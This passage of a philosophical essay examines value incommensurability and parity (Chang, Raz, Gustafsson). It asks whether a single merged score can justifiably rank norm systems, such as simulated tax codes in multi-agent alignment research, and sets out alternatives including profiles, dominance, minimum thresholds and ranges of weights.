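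Alan Hájek and Rabinowicz extend the idea from pairs to whole rankings. Wang (2025) quotes their jury analogy in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*. Each juror has one of the permissible rankings, and one option is better than another if all jurors rank it higher. If some jurors prefer one option and others prefer the other, the options are unranked. The jurors can stand for the conflicting inclinations of a single person.

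The legislator considers every weight of equality between 1 and 2. Improving the fairness code slightly changes which option ranks higher under a few of these weights, but the ranking still depends on the weight, so the overall verdict stays the same.

Broome could use the same weightings, but on his vagueness view it is indeterminate which one is correct. On the jury view, all of them are acceptable, and since nobody is required to prefer either code, it is false that either is better.

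Johan Gustafsson has questioned whether permissible preferences make parity less mysterious. He argues that if Chang's argument shows that there is a fourth relation between the values of two things, the same reasoning shows that there is a fourth attitude besides preferring either one and being indifferent. Rabinowicz's definition uses only the familiar attitudes, so anyone who accepts Chang's argument would have to explain why it applies to values but not to attitudes.

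Erik Carlson defines parity formally, using only "better", "worse" and "equally good". In *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, Arto Laitinen and Otto Sahlgren describe it informally in similar terms. Two options are on a par if neither is better and a minor improvement to either would not make it better than the other, but a major one would. This test is useful but seems too generous for Chang's purposes. In her example about your welfare and mine, raising yours from 9 to 9.5 leaves the two states unranked, and raising it to 10 makes one of them better. The states would pass the test, yet Chang considers them incomparable.

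### Committing to an option

Chang thinks that parity leaves a special role for the will. We usually choose for reasons that the options give us, such as a good salary or interesting work. When options are on a par, these reasons don't settle the choice. We can then commit ourselves to one option and so create a new reason to choose it. If you commit to being a philosopher, you have more reason to be a philosopher than a lawyer, although neither career was better before you committed. You could also drift into one career because it is easier. Chang thinks this is permissible but wastes our ability to decide who we are.

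Commitment may also solve the problem of the two choices. A legislator who commits to the compatibility code has a reason to keep it when someone later offers her the original fairness code, so she does not end up with a worse code than the improved fairness code she turned down.

Boot doubts that parity helps us choose. Raz had already said that we may choose either of two incomparable options and that the will decides between them, and the same is true of options on a par. In both cases, a person who swaps back and forth between the options can end up worse off in the same way, and can avoid this by taking past choices into account. It is also unclear why commitments should create reasons only in cases of parity. Laitinen and Sahlgren point out that people can promise to do what they already had enough reason to do, and even what they had enough reason not to do.

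### What Chang and Goodman conclude about AI

*Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman 2021) applies Chang's theory to machine learning. Training a model requires an objective function, which reduces everything good and bad about a result to one number. If some results are on a par, no single number represents their value correctly. The same problem affects plans to align AI by letting it infer a person's objective function from her choices. Alice may take apple pie instead of lemon sorbet because she found them on a par and committed to the pie, but an observer who assumes that one option must be better than, worse than or equal to the other will conclude that she likes pie at least as much. In Goodman's view, part of what she values did not exist until she chose.

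Goodman's main case is an algorithm that recommends job candidates and has to be fair to men and women. Researchers have proposed more than 20 definitions of fairness. Goodman cites a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that three attractive conditions cannot generally hold together: predictions are equally well calibrated for both groups, good candidates have the same average score in both groups, and poor candidates do too. He concludes that some definitions of fairness are on a par, that only people can commit to one of them, and that it would be wrong to leave this choice to AI.

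The proof that the conditions conflict does not establish parity. Equality and fairness also conflict in the tax simulation, yet the legislator ranks the merged-score code above the fairness code. To show that two definitions are on a par, Goodman would have to show that neither is better for the job in question, and that this would still be true if one were slightly improved.

In *Human in the Loop!*, a chapter in a 2024 book on AI morality, Chang accepts that machines will make more and more choices for us, as banking algorithms already do with mortgages. She proposes that designers build machines that recognise hard choices, her term for choices between options on a par, and hand these to people. In her view, existing designs for handling uncertainty are not enough. When we are uncertain which option is better, when the options are incomparable, or when a vague word makes the answer indeterminate,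 nothing about how the options relate rules out flipping a coin, but she thinks parity never makes flipping a coin permissible.

In a 2026 interview with *Cherwell*, an Oxford student newspaper, Ruth Chang said that AI systems assume there are only three comparative relations and force a solution to hard choices. When the interviewer suggested that they would still do well in all the easy cases, Chang compared them to well-meaning parents who choose your career and your spouse. Their choices may not be bad, but if you always follow them, you become the person your parents wanted. She thinks the problem is fixable, though at considerable expense.

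### Which choices to hand back, and to whom

Wang agrees that AI agents built to optimise cannot recognise hard choices. Those that add up weighted objectives always find a best option or a tie. Those that list the Pareto-undominated options cannot tell a hard choice from an easy one, since even preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake would both be on the list if enjoying cake were one of the objectives. But he thinks that Chang and Goodman go wrong in several ways:

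- They do not specify which kind of AI they mean. A language model can call a choice hard and explain why, and neither of them discusses this.
- They do not explain why a machine that chooses for us has to recognise hard choices. Older software never did, and people were content to use it.
- Handing choices to people often defeats the purpose of automation. A self-driving car may face many hard choices on one journey, and stopping to ask the driver about each would be dangerous.
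- They define hard choices by reasons that run out, whereas AI systems do not respond to reasons at all.

The point about driving seems the strongest, and it counts against Chang's remedy even if parity is real. The point about reasons is less damaging, because Chang's proposal requires a machine to detect when a person's reasons would run out, and a machine might learn to do this without having reasons of its own. Wang outlines a design that gives an agent several sets of weights, like the jury, and treats a choice as hard when the sets disagree. He also rejects Chang's view of coin flips. If Lisbon is cheaper for a holiday and Barcelona has better architecture, choosing between them at random seems fine to him, even if the choice is hard.

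Laitinen and Sahlgren are more worried about how a machine could learn parity. A system can learn how tall each person is and work out who is taller. Because parity is not transitive, they argue, a system would have to learn about pairs directly, from people's judgments of which pairs are on a par. Such data would be far more complex. They see this as a problem for AI if Chang is right, not as evidence against her.

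Laitinen and Sahlgren also ask whose commitment should settle a robot's hard choices. A robot cannot commit itself in Chang's sense, because it lacks the personal authority that lets people bind themselves by promises. Its designers could program it always to choose option P over option R, but then it would not recognise the choice as hard, and it would face a new hard choice if offered a slightly better version of R. Designers may also lack the standing to commit on other people's behalf, just as someone who rigs a voting machine controls the result but does not cast the citizens' votes. The robot could instead ask its user to decide each case, as when a delivery robot phones her, but it would then be less autonomous. Laitinen and Sahlgren end by suggesting that it may be enough for a robot to treat the options as good enough and choose either.

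Deciding whose commitment counts is harder when a system affects many people. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) extends parity from one person weighing several values to stakeholders with different interests and unequal power, and concludes that hard choices in AI development are political. The paper is right that someone's interests will lose out in these choices. But stakeholders can disagree even if each has a complete ranking and finds nothing hard to compare. A machine that detected parity in each person's values would then find none, and the group would still have to decide whose ranking to follow.

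## The argument that incommensurability invalidates a single score

Ruth Chang's objection to AI systems, that they recognise only three comparative relations, applies to alignment scores too. Nobody has to accept parity to make the objection, because it works equally well if the options are incomparable. In full, the argument goes:

1. Anyone who ranks sets of norms by a single score asserts that a set with a higher score is better overall, and that sets with the same score are equally good.
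2. Of any two numbers, one is larger or they are equal. A single score therefore leaves no two sets of norms unranked.
3. When values conflict, some sets of norms are unranked.
4. So anyone who ranks sets of norms by a single score asserts some rankings that do not exist.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of single scores has to reject one of them. But the conclusion implies only that some of the rankings are false, not that the score is meaningless.

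### Why a score leaves no gaps

Giving unranked codes the same score does not get around the second premise, for the same reason that parity cannot be a tie. The compatibility code would have to share a score with both the fairness code and its improved version, so those two would score the same even though the improved version is better. The essay *Why Not Subagents?* points out that this problem arises whenever an option is unranked against two others and one of those two is better than the other.

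Among Montes and Sierra's four tax codes, no option is in that position. The legislator leaves only one pair unranked, and the product rule happens to give both codes in that pair 0.56, so in this example equal scores could represent the missing ranking. But a search compares thousands of codes, many only slightly different, so it would soon find one like the improved fairness code. The second premise therefore holds for any realistic use of a score.

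### What a designer means by a score

The first premise is more doubtful, because designers can mean different things by a score. Sierra and colleagues seem to mean it as a description, since they read a preference of 0 as equal preference and a positive relative alignment as better alignment. They say that trade-offs lead an agent to form overall preferences for groups of values, and the merged number is supposed to measure those preferences. We can call this the representation reading.

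Scores meant in this way describe an agent's preferences, not what is truly better. This makes the third premise easier to deny in some cases, since a particular legislator might have a complete ranking even if the correct ranking has gaps. But a designer who offers a score as a description should give evidence that the preferences it describes exist. For one legislator, that means asking about her trade-offs, as in conjoint measurement, and checking that her answers are consistent. If she sometimes has no answer, the score describes her inaccurately.

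A score can instead be a decision rule, a procedure for choosing that makes no claim about which option is better. A country sets its voting age at 18 because it needs a line somewhere, and a precise line is easier to apply fairly than a judgement about each voter. It does not claim that people become mature on their eighteenth birthday. Wang describes self-driving cars similarly. The car's software constantly chooses a path by adding up weighted scores for safety, comfort, progress, energy use and other factors. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, and Wang says nobody claims that the weights are a defensible ethical judgement.

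On this reading the first premise is false, but the designer still has to justify the rule. At a minimum, the rule must respect the rankings that do exist. If a score always gives the better of two comparable options a higher number, the option with the highest score can't be worse than any other. Montes and Sierra's product fails this test, even as a decision rule, because it ranks the untaxed society above the equality code, which does better on both values.

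Passing the test isn't enough either, because many rules pass it and lead to different choices. The voting age affects everyone in the same way, and a year more or less does limited harm, but the weights an autonomous car uses determine who bears how much risk. Wang mentions an argument that the real ethical content of autonomous driving lies in how risk falls on people during ordinary journeys. When engineers call their weights pragmatic, they explain how they chose them without giving the people on the road a reason to accept them.

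Wang's example of donated livers shows a better way of using a decision rule. Sharing livers over longer distances gets them to sicker patients but damages more of them in transit. Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies on historical American data. One policy ranks all the candidates in the country by a single number, medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance, so nobody has to weigh urgency against distance in an emergency. To compare the policies themselves, the researchers reported total deaths, differences in access between regions, transport distances and how many transplants went to patients at each level of severity. They identified the policies that others dominated and left the choice among the rest to policymakers, who have time to deliberate.

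Finally, a designer can use a score to summarise her own choices. "With my grading functions and the product rule, this code scores 0.66" is a true statement about a calculation, and anyone can check it if she publishes the formulas. This reading is the easiest to defend, but it gives other people little reason to act on the score. A council that wants to rely on the number needs to know what the designer chose and why, and it needs the separate scores to see what it would be giving up. If the designer tells the council that one code is "better aligned" than another without mentioning her choices, she goes beyond this reading and makes the claim in the first premise.

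### How many rankings are missing

The incommensurability of values does not by itself support the third premise. Two codes can be comparable even though equality and fairness have no common unit, just as the policy of proportional punishment in Chang's example is comparable with the meter maid's act of mercy.

Many comparisons of norms are also close to Pareto dominance. Suppose someone found a tax code that scored 0.95 on equality and 0.92 on fairness. It would not dominate the fairness code, which scores 0.60 on equality but 0.93 on fairness. But under a weighted sum, the fairness code would win only if fairness counted more than 35 times as much as equality. A legislator can reject a weight that high without knowing the right one.

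The number of pairs she cannot rank depends on how imprecise her trade-offs are. The four tax codes form six pairs. If equality counts between one and two times as much as fairness, she can rank every pair except the fairness code and the compatibility code. If equality might count up to six times as much, the only pair she can rank is the merged-score code and the fairness code. A score based on any weight in her range would get five of the six comparisons right in the first case but only one in the second, where the other five would depend on which weight the designer happened to choose.

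People who think that apparent gaps come from ignorance or vagueness reject the third premise altogether. For them, one of the two codes is better or they are equally good, though we may be unable to find out which, or it may be indeterminate. Single scores are not much safer on these views. If the cause is ignorance, the designer asserts a ranking that may be false and has no evidence for it. If the cause is vagueness, she states as definite something that is not. A critic can therefore replace the third premise with a weaker one:

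- When values conflict, there are pairs of norm sets for which nobody can show which is better.

On this version of the argument, anyone who ranks norms by a single score asserts some rankings without support. This version is easier to defend than the original because it does not depend on who is right about Raz's lawyer and clarinettist. Like the original, it does not apply to a score that its designer offers only as a decision rule or a summary.

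### Paying for what you already have

Critics can also attack the third premise by arguing that gaps in a ranking are irrational because they expose people to foreseeable losses. A money pump is a series of trades that ends with someone paying for a thing she could have kept for free. The legislator goes through a simple version when she turns down the improved fairness code for the compatibility code, then swaps that for the original fairness code. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson calls such a scheme non-forcing, because at each step she could reasonably have chosen otherwise.

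He therefore constructs one that leaves no way out. Suppose the legislator has the compatibility code and a consultant tells her in advance about four offers. The fees are too small to settle the comparison between the two codes.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps the compatibility code and pays one fee | Gets offer 2 |
| 2 | Keeps the compatibility code and pays two fees | Gets offer 3 |
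| 3 | Gets the fairness code without a fee | Gets offer 4 |
| 4 | Gets the fairness code and pays one fee | Keeps the compatibility code without a fee |

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the reasoning runs backwards from the last offer:

1. At offer 4, she prefers neither outcome, so she might choose either.
2. At offer 3, declining could leave her with the fairness code and a fee. That is worse than the fairness code without a fee, and declining cannot lead to anything she prefers to it. So she accepts.
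3. At offer 2, she is therefore choosing between the compatibility code with two fees and the fairness code with none. She prefers neither, so she might choose either.
4. At offer 1, declining could leave her paying two fees instead of one, and it cannot lead to anything she prefers to paying one. So she accepts, and pays to keep a code that she already had.

If she regarded the two codes as equally good, any fee would make her prefer the code without it. She would refuse to pay at offer 4 and end up paying no fee. Gustafsson concludes that rationality requires complete preferences, and he uses this conclusion in his arguments for other axioms of expected utility theory, such as transitivity and independence.

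The weak point is an assumption he calls Decision-Tree Separability, under which the rationality of a choice depends only on what the person can still get, not on what she has already turned down. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *there are no coherence theorems*, proposes that people with incomplete preferences never choose anything they regard as worse than an option they have already turned down. At offer 4, the legislator has already turned down the fairness code without a fee, so she refuses to pay a fee for it. At offer 2, she has already turned down paying one fee, so she refuses to pay two. So she can safely decline offer 1.

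The essay also argues that the policy never makes people act against their preferences if their strict preferences are transitive and they know the offers in advance. Suppose someone has turned down X, and only Y and Z remain. The policy forbids Y because it is worse than X, yet she prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. She would have known in advance that both remaining options were worse than X, so she would not have turned X down.

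Gustafsson examines six versions of the idea that people should stick to their plans. If the plan requires her to choose against her own preference, he thinks following it is irrational. If she has to change her preferences to avoid the loss, he takes this as evidence that her earlier preferences were irrational. The Conservative Approach, on which people follow a plan unless they prefer to deviate from it, avoids both problems. Gustafsson concedes that if rationality required this approach, it would block his argument for completeness. But he objects that it gives her no good reason to refuse at offer 4, because the reason against paying for the fairness code was that she could have had it for nothing, and she no longer can.

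This objection shows that someone who ignored her earlier choices might not be irrational at offer 4. It is less clear why someone who considers them should have to pay a fee at offer 1 to avoid a mistake she knows she won't make. Gustafsson replies that his argument does not depend on what she expects to do later. But that is because it assumes that her earlier choices can't matter, and she loses nothing by using them to settle a choice that her preferences leave open. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops a formal rule of this kind, in which people choose among whole plans they find acceptable, and derives conditions under which they avoid sure losses.

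A person who follows such a policy need not have a complete ranking, because her choice between the fairness code and the compatibility code depends on what she has already turned down. If she has turned down an improved version of either code, she will refuse the original version of that code and keep the other. No single score requires her to choose the compatibility code in one case and the fairness code in the other.

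Such losses may also be less of a worry in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some choices, such as careers, bring success only if people stick with them, so the reasons for choosing them are also reasons against constant switching. Similarly, a government that replaced its tax code every year would never see most of the effects it chose the code for.

*Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016), also by Gustafsson, distinguishes the view that rational preferences can be incomplete from the view that they can be indeterminate. If vagueness makes the legislator's preferences indeterminate between exact weightings, each weighting still ranks every pair, so she can avoid paying by choosing one and following it throughout.

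Even if Gustafsson is right, a money pump shows only how a rational person's preferences must be structured. It does not show that either the fairness code or the compatibility code is better, since any complete ranking that kept her clear judgements would protect her equally well. This is a good argument for using a single score as a decision rule, but not for thinking that the score describes a ranking that already existed.

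### Gaps and averages over chances

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, argue against unranked outcomes without using any trades. Suppose that an artist's life and a banker's life are unranked, and stay unranked if the artist's life becomes slightly better. Two people face one of two lotteries, both decided by a coin:

- In the first lottery, one person becomes an artist and the other a banker, and the coin decides which.
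- In the second lottery, heads gives both people the slightly better artist's life, and tails makes both of them bankers.

In both lotteries, two people each have a half chance of being an artist and a half chance of being a banker. The first lottery always produces one artist and one banker. The second produces either two artists or two bankers, and its artists have better lives than the artist in the first. The second lottery is therefore better for each person, and surely better overall. But none of its possible outcomes is better than any outcome of the first, because neither two artists nor two bankers are ranked against one artist and one banker. Tarsney and colleagues find it very plausible that a lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its outcomes is better than one of the other's, a principle they call Negative Dominance. If it is true, the second lottery is not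 better. So either Negative Dominance is false, or what is better for everyone is not always better overall, or there are no gaps in the ranking.

They think people who believe in gaps would most naturally give up Negative Dominance, which those who average alignment scores have already done. Suppose two towns need a tax code. One plan gives the fairness code to one town and the compatibility code to the other. Under another plan, a coin toss decides whether both towns get the improved fairness code or both get the compatibility code. The table shows the sum of the two towns' scores under the two weightings at the ends of the legislator's range.

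| Outcome | Equal weights | Equality counts double |
|---|---|---|
| One town with each code | 1.505 | 1.450 |
| Both with the improved fairness code | 1.540 | 1.433 |
| Both with the compatibility code | 1.480 | 1.480 |
| Average of the two coin outcomes | 1.510 | 1.457 |

The legislator does not rank either outcome of the coin flip against having one town with each code, because each outcome scores higher under one weighting and lower under the other. But the coin's average score is higher under both weightings, so the legislator prefers the coin. This seems reasonable, since each town has the same chances as before of getting each kind of code, and one of the codes has improved.

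*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) instead explores giving up the independence axiom of expected utility theory, after showing that the axiom conflicts with Negative Dominance when preferences have gaps over a rich enough range of outcomes. Without the axiom, designers lose the usual justification for averaging over simulated runs, which would affect those who use several scores as much as those who use one.

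### Whether consequentialism requires commensurable values

Sierra and colleagues give a different reason to reject the third premise, claiming in a footnote that consequentialism "eventually commits to commensurable values". In the main text, they say consequentialism lets us assess the state of the world, and so compare two states and prefer one. The footnote's claim is right about traditional utilitarianism, which judges actions by adding up units of welfare. But consequentialism in general is only the view that the rightness of an action depends on how good its outcomes are. Commensurable values follow only if we also assume that outcomes form a complete ranking and that a complete ranking needs a common unit.

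The second assumption is false. A legislator who puts fairness first and uses equality only to break ties can rank every pair of societies. She judges them entirely by their outcomes, and she has no exchange rate between the two values.

The first assumption is also unnecessary. A consequentialist can adopt Amartya Sen's weaker requirement, maximising, under which an action is right if no available action has a better outcome. If the merged-score code were unavailable, she could say that the fairness code and the compatibility code were both right choices and the equality code a wrong one. Tarsney and colleagues also mention philosophers who hold that two worlds are unranked if the only difference between them is that one contains an extra person. Someone who believes this can still judge actions by their outcomes.

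Chang thinks maximising is too permissive. She compares it to being legally justified in brushing your teeth three times a day. You are justified only because the law does not cover how often you brush. In her view, practical reason covers everything we choose to do, so a choice is not justified merely because no reason defeated it. When options are incomparable, she says, we can only "plump" for one, outside the scope of reason.

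This is a serious objection if most of our choices are like that, but Sen's test still rules out every option that is worse than another, including the equality code here. The legislator may be choosing arbitrarily between the remaining two, but she has a reason not to adopt the equality code. van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, go further and conclude that arguments like Raz's need not reveal any problem for the possibility of rational choice.

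Sierra and colleagues add in the same footnote that consequentialists need not commit to any particular aggregation function, since a single system may have several ways of computing one. This fits badly with the claim that values are commensurable. If equality and fairness had a common unit, we could convert both into it and add them up, with no need to choose an aggregation function. The mean ranks the fairness code above the compatibility code and the minimum ranks it below, so someone who would accept either rule is treating the result as a decision rule, whatever she believes about values.

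### Exchange rates that choices reveal

Perhaps "eventually" in the footnote means when somebody has to act. The legislator will adopt one of the codes, and a defender of single scores can say that this choice reveals her exchange rate. If she takes the fairness code, she shows that she values one more evader in the poorest fifth at more than 0.074 on the Gini index. On this view, a score only makes explicit what she has to decide anyway.

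Wang describes the kind of case from which economists developed the idea of revealed preference. If a shopper buys 3 apples and 4 oranges when 5 apples and 2 oranges would have cost no more, then on this theory she prefers what she bought. Wang points out that the theory assumes completeness from the start, so it can't detect gaps in her preferences. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* notes that revealed preferences are complete almost by definition, but preferences in the psychological sense are quite naturally incomplete.

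A forced choice does not show which of these situations a person is in. *There are no coherence theorems* imagines a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone who picks the egg may prefer it, or she may have had no preference and picked at random. Adding a dollar to one side tests whether she was indifferent, as in the small improvement argument.

A series of choices can also imply exchange rates that contradict each other. When the legislator gave up the improved fairness code for the compatibility code, her choice implied that equality counts at least 1.46 times as much as fairness. When she later took the original fairness code instead, her choice implied that equality counts at most 1.36 times as much. An economist could conclude that she made a mistake or changed her mind, but perhaps neither choice reflected an exchange rate. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) describes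 a weaker theory by Eliaz and Ok, in which a choice implies only that the chosen option is not inferior to the others. This theory can account for choices that come from incomplete preferences, although the paper's experimental data also show signs of intransitive preferences.

There is still good reason to use one fixed rate, even if its exact value is arbitrary. Suppose the northern region of a country lets its Gini index rise by 0.10 to put one more evader in the poorest fifth, while the southern region refuses to let its index rise by 0.05 for the same result. If they had made the opposite decisions, the country would have just as many evaders in the poorest fifth, and the total rise in the two indices would have been half as large. Any fixed rate between 0.05 and 0.10 would have prevented this, even if nobody could say why it should be 0.07 and not 0.08.

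A score can support meaningful statements even if its exact value depends on an arbitrary choice of weights. By analogy with the test for meaningfulness in measurement theory, we can ask whether a statement stays true under every weight the legislator allows. "The merged-score code is the best of the four" stays true, so it does not matter which of those weights the score uses. "The fairness code is better than the compatibility code by 0.025" is true only if the two values have equal weight. It is a mistake to report both statements with the same confidence. Rounding does not help, because the two codes' plain means round to 0.8 and 0.7, which makes the difference look larger.

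## Assessing norms without a single number

When a comparison between two tax codes depends on a weight that nobody can justify, a designer can avoid giving each code a single score. She can report the equality and fairness scores separately, or combine them without assuming an exact exchange rate between them. Either way, she usually has to accept that some codes will stay unranked.

### Profiles

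The simplest alternative is a profile, which lists a code's score on each value. It follows Montes and Sierra's procedure but stops before multiplying the grades. For example, a council that sees the equality code's profile knows why the code's merged score is low.

A profile needs no exchange rate, but it doesn't determine which norm to choose. Council members still have to decide, and they may weigh the two columns at rates they never state, which is harder to check than a published formula. A profile also shows only the values that somebody decided to list. Neither column shows the law-abiding agents whom the fairness code impoverishes, but the designer can add a column for them without first deciding how much weight to give it.

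### Undominated codes

We can shorten a list of profiles by dropping every code that another code dominates. To do this, we only need to know which of two codes does better on each value. Once we have the average scores, stretching or bending either scale makes no difference as long as the order stays the same. The choice of end points, which determined whether the fairness code or the compatibility code had the higher mean, therefore doesn't matter here.

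The untaxed society drops out because all four tax codes beat it on both values. The four codes all stay, since none dominates another.

Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023), in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, build a search called NOVA around this idea. They adapt the tax simulation to give different parties different values. The government wants equality, and the middle wealth group wants fairness. The richest group wants as large a share of total wealth as possible, the second-richest wants the largest gain from the common fund, and the poorest wants a low tax rate for itself. The researchers give the second-poorest group no value, to see how other parties' values affect it.

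NOVA treats each value as a separate objective. Like Montes and Sierra's search, it uses an evolutionary algorithm to find tax codes, but it looks for a whole set of undominated codes instead of one winner. Dominance compares codes on each objective separately, so the five objectives don't need a common range. In one result, the second-richest group's gain scores 1.05, above the top of the equality scale, and an average would have to account for that difference in range.

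Riad and colleagues compared four algorithms over 30 runs each, mainly by hypervolume, the area (or volume, with more than two values) between the codes an algorithm finds and a worst-case reference point. With equality and fairness alone, NSGA-II averaged 0.90, two others averaged about 0.86, and MOMBI2 averaged 0.03 because other codes dominated most of those it found. With all five values, NSGA-II came last with 0.32, while MOMBI2 averaged 0.38 and was statistically tied with the best. The set of codes a council sees therefore depends on the algorithm, and a code may be missing from the set even if no other code dominates it.

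The citizens vote to choose one code from the set. Each citizen picks one norm setting at random, such as the fine or the tax rate for her own group, gives it a weight of about 0.8 and splits the rest among the other settings. She then votes for the code with the highest weighted sum. The method therefore uses weights again, but for taxes and fines rather than equality and fairness. The values only determine which codes are on the ballot. In the run with five values, the winning code taxed the poorest group at 71%, the highest rate of any group, although that group valued only a low tax rate.

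With two values, the winning code scored 0.86 on equality and 0.80 on fairness, and Riad and colleagues conclude that NOVA did better than Montes and Sierra's search. If the scores are comparable, this code dominates the compatibility code, which scored 0.74 on both values. It does not dominate the equality code or the fairness code, because each scores higher on its own value.

But the scores may not be comparable, because the published settings break the rules of the scenario. The chance of catching an evader is 92%, although the limit is 50%, and the shares of the common fund add up to 276% instead of 100%. Perhaps the program rescaled these numbers before simulating the code. If it didn't, the simulated government caught far more evaders than Montes and Sierra allow and paid out more than the common fund held.

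Dominance also has a limitation that better data would not remove. In an earlier version of the paper, Riad and colleagues explicitly assume that the government gives equal priority to every group's values. A search for undominated codes cannot give one value more priority than another. Barring ties, the code that gives the richest group the largest share of wealth is undominated, whatever its effect on equality.

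The list of undominated codes also grows quickly with the number of values. Suppose 100 codes have random, unrelated scores on equality and fairness, and we sort them from best to worst on equality. The code in place k is undominated only if its fairness score is higher than that of every code before it, which has a 1 in k chance. So we should expect 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100, or about five, undominated codes. With five unrelated values, a similar calculation gives about 44.

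### Minimum scores

Another way to shorten the list is to require a minimum for each value. Montes and Sierra use the same minimum, d, for every value when they measure how compatible the values are. If d is 0.6, the fairness, merged-score and compatibility codes qualify. At 0.7 only the merged-score and compatibility codes qualify, and at 0.72 only the compatibility code does. At 0.75 none of the four qualifies.

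Applying a single minimum to both values compares their levels, so the result depends on where each scale starts and ends. A designer can avoid this by setting a separate minimum for each value, in units that she and the public understand. She might require a Gini index of at most 0.20 and at least nine evaders in the poorest fifth. The fairness code and the merged-score code both meet these requirements, and renumbering either scale doesn't change that result, provided she converts the minimum too.

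However, minimums ignore all differences among codes that pass, and they let a small difference near the threshold decide whether a code passes. The merged-score code has an average Gini index of 0.145, so it passes a limit of 0.15 and fails one of 0.14. If no code passes, the designer needs a fallback rule.

A code can meet a minimum average score and still fall below that minimum in many of the simulated runs, so the designer should also report how many runs meet it. Montes and Sierra mention that one could grade every state along a path, not just the last one, and take the lowest grade. A code that caused years of hardship could then no longer pass just because it ended well.

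### From a ranking of values to a ranking of norms

Many people find it easier to rank free movement above safety than to say how much more it matters. In *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020) have the designer supply only a ranking of the values, with ties allowed, and a list of which norms promote which values.

A larger version of the airport example has seven candidate norms. Free crossing promotes free movement and is incompatible with the other six, which promote safety through an identity check, a passport check, a security check and three versions of the form. In the case considered here, free movement ranks above safety.

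1. Group the norms by the value they promote, and rank the groups as the values are ranked. Free crossing, alone in its group, comes above the six safety norms.
2. Rank the single norms by counting how often each appears in the top group, and look at the next group only to break ties. Free crossing appears once in the top group and the safety norms never do, so free crossing comes first and the safety norms tie.
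3. Rank sets of norms in the same way. Free crossing has one norm at the top level. An identity check, a security check and a form together have none at the top level and three at the second. Free crossing wins because it is ahead at the top level.

Seven norms make 128 possible sets, and each further norm doubles the number. To avoid listing them all, Serramia and colleagues convert the ranking into points. Each safety norm gets 1 point and free crossing gets 7, one more than all the safety norms together. They prove that ranking the sets by total points gives the same order as the three steps. The total is a single number, but only the order of the totals matters, so giving free crossing 8 or 700 points would work just as well.

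Serramia and colleagues object to their group's earlier utility method, under which three safety norms beat free crossing by 3 to 2. They argue that this result goes against the ranking of values and favours values that many norms support.

But a person can rank free movement above safety without believing that it outweighs any amount of safety. The new method assumes that it does, so the airport ends up with no passport control, security check or form. The utility method assumed an exchange rate of two to one, which doesn't follow from the ranking either. The bias towards values with many norms also comes back if free movement and safety are tied. Every norm then counts the same, so the largest set wins, and the three safety norms are again chosen over free crossing.

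The method also assumes completeness. Serramia and colleagues chose rankings instead of partial orders because a ranking gives a preference between any two items. Their input no longer contains numbers, but the method still ranks or ties any two sets of norms, so it can't represent a legislator who leaves some sets unranked.

The method also treats each norm as either promoting a value or not, and assumes that adding a norm always improves a set. *Value-aligned norm selection* (Serramia Amoros, 2021) extends it with labels for different degrees of promotion and demotion. Montes and Sierra also object that this line of work takes the link between norms and values as given instead of testing what the norms bring about.

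If we applied the same strict priority to the average scores of the four tax codes, the equality code would win whenever equality came first, and the fairness code would win whenever fairness did. The merged-score code and the compatibility code could never win, because neither scores highest on any single value. This seems a serious drawback, since many people would want to consider compromises like these.

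### Ranges of weights

A legislator who finds strict priority too extreme and an exact weight too precise can use a range of weights. Let w be the share of the total weight that equality gets, so that fairness gets 1 − w. The four codes then score:

- Equality code: 0.95w − 0.28(1 − w), or 1.23w − 0.28
- Fairness code: 0.93 − 0.33w
- Merged-score code: 0.88 − 0.17w
- Compatibility code: 0.74

Setting two of these equal gives the weight at which the two codes swap ranks. For example, the fairness code and the merged-score code tie when 0.05 = 0.16w, so w is about 0.31. The last column of the table converts each weight into an exchange rate that doesn't depend on the scales.

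| Weight of equality | Best code | Rise in the Gini index that one more evader in the poorest fifth is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.31 | Fairness code | More than 0.22 |
| 0.31 to 0.82 | Merged-score code | 0.02 to 0.22 |
| 0.824 to 0.829 | Compatibility code | About 0.02 |
| Above 0.83 | Equality code | Less than 0.02 |

If the legislator allows weights from 0.4 to 0.6, the merged-score code is best under every weight. If she allows weights from 0.2 to 0.6, the best code depends on the weight, because the fairness code is best below 0.31. She can still rule out the equality code and the compatibility code, which are not best under any weight in that range.

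Agreement on the best code does not guarantee agreement on the whole ranking. The fairness code and the compatibility code change places at about 0.58, which is within the range of 0.4 to 0.6, so she leaves those two unranked even though she knows which code to adopt.

The compatibility code has the highest weighted mean only for a very narrow range of weights, and its lead there is always less than 0.001. Montes and Sierra publish their scores to two decimal places, so this range may be an effect of rounding. A code can be undominated and still not have the highest weighted mean for any choice of weights. A search that used weighted means would almost certainly have missed the compatibility code. A designer who wants balanced codes should not rely only on trying a range of weights.

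The range of weights is also meaningless unless the scales are given. If the equality scale started at a Gini index of 0.5 instead of 1, the merged-score code would win at every weight from about 0.19 to 0.70, so the choice of code would no longer change between weights of 0.2 and 0.6. The legislator should therefore state her range as exchange rates. On the original scales, a weight of 0.6 makes one more evader in the poorest fifth worth a rise of 0.067 in the Gini index, and a weight of 0.4 makes it worth 0.15. A weight of 0.2 makes it worth 0.40, which is more than all the inequality the society started with. Hardly anybody would defend that rate, although a weight of 0.2 looks moderate.

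### Telling unranked codes from equally good ones

A range of weights can also distinguish unranked options from equally good ones. A weighted mean and a list of undominated options both lose this distinction. Wang calls this loss the Identification Problem.

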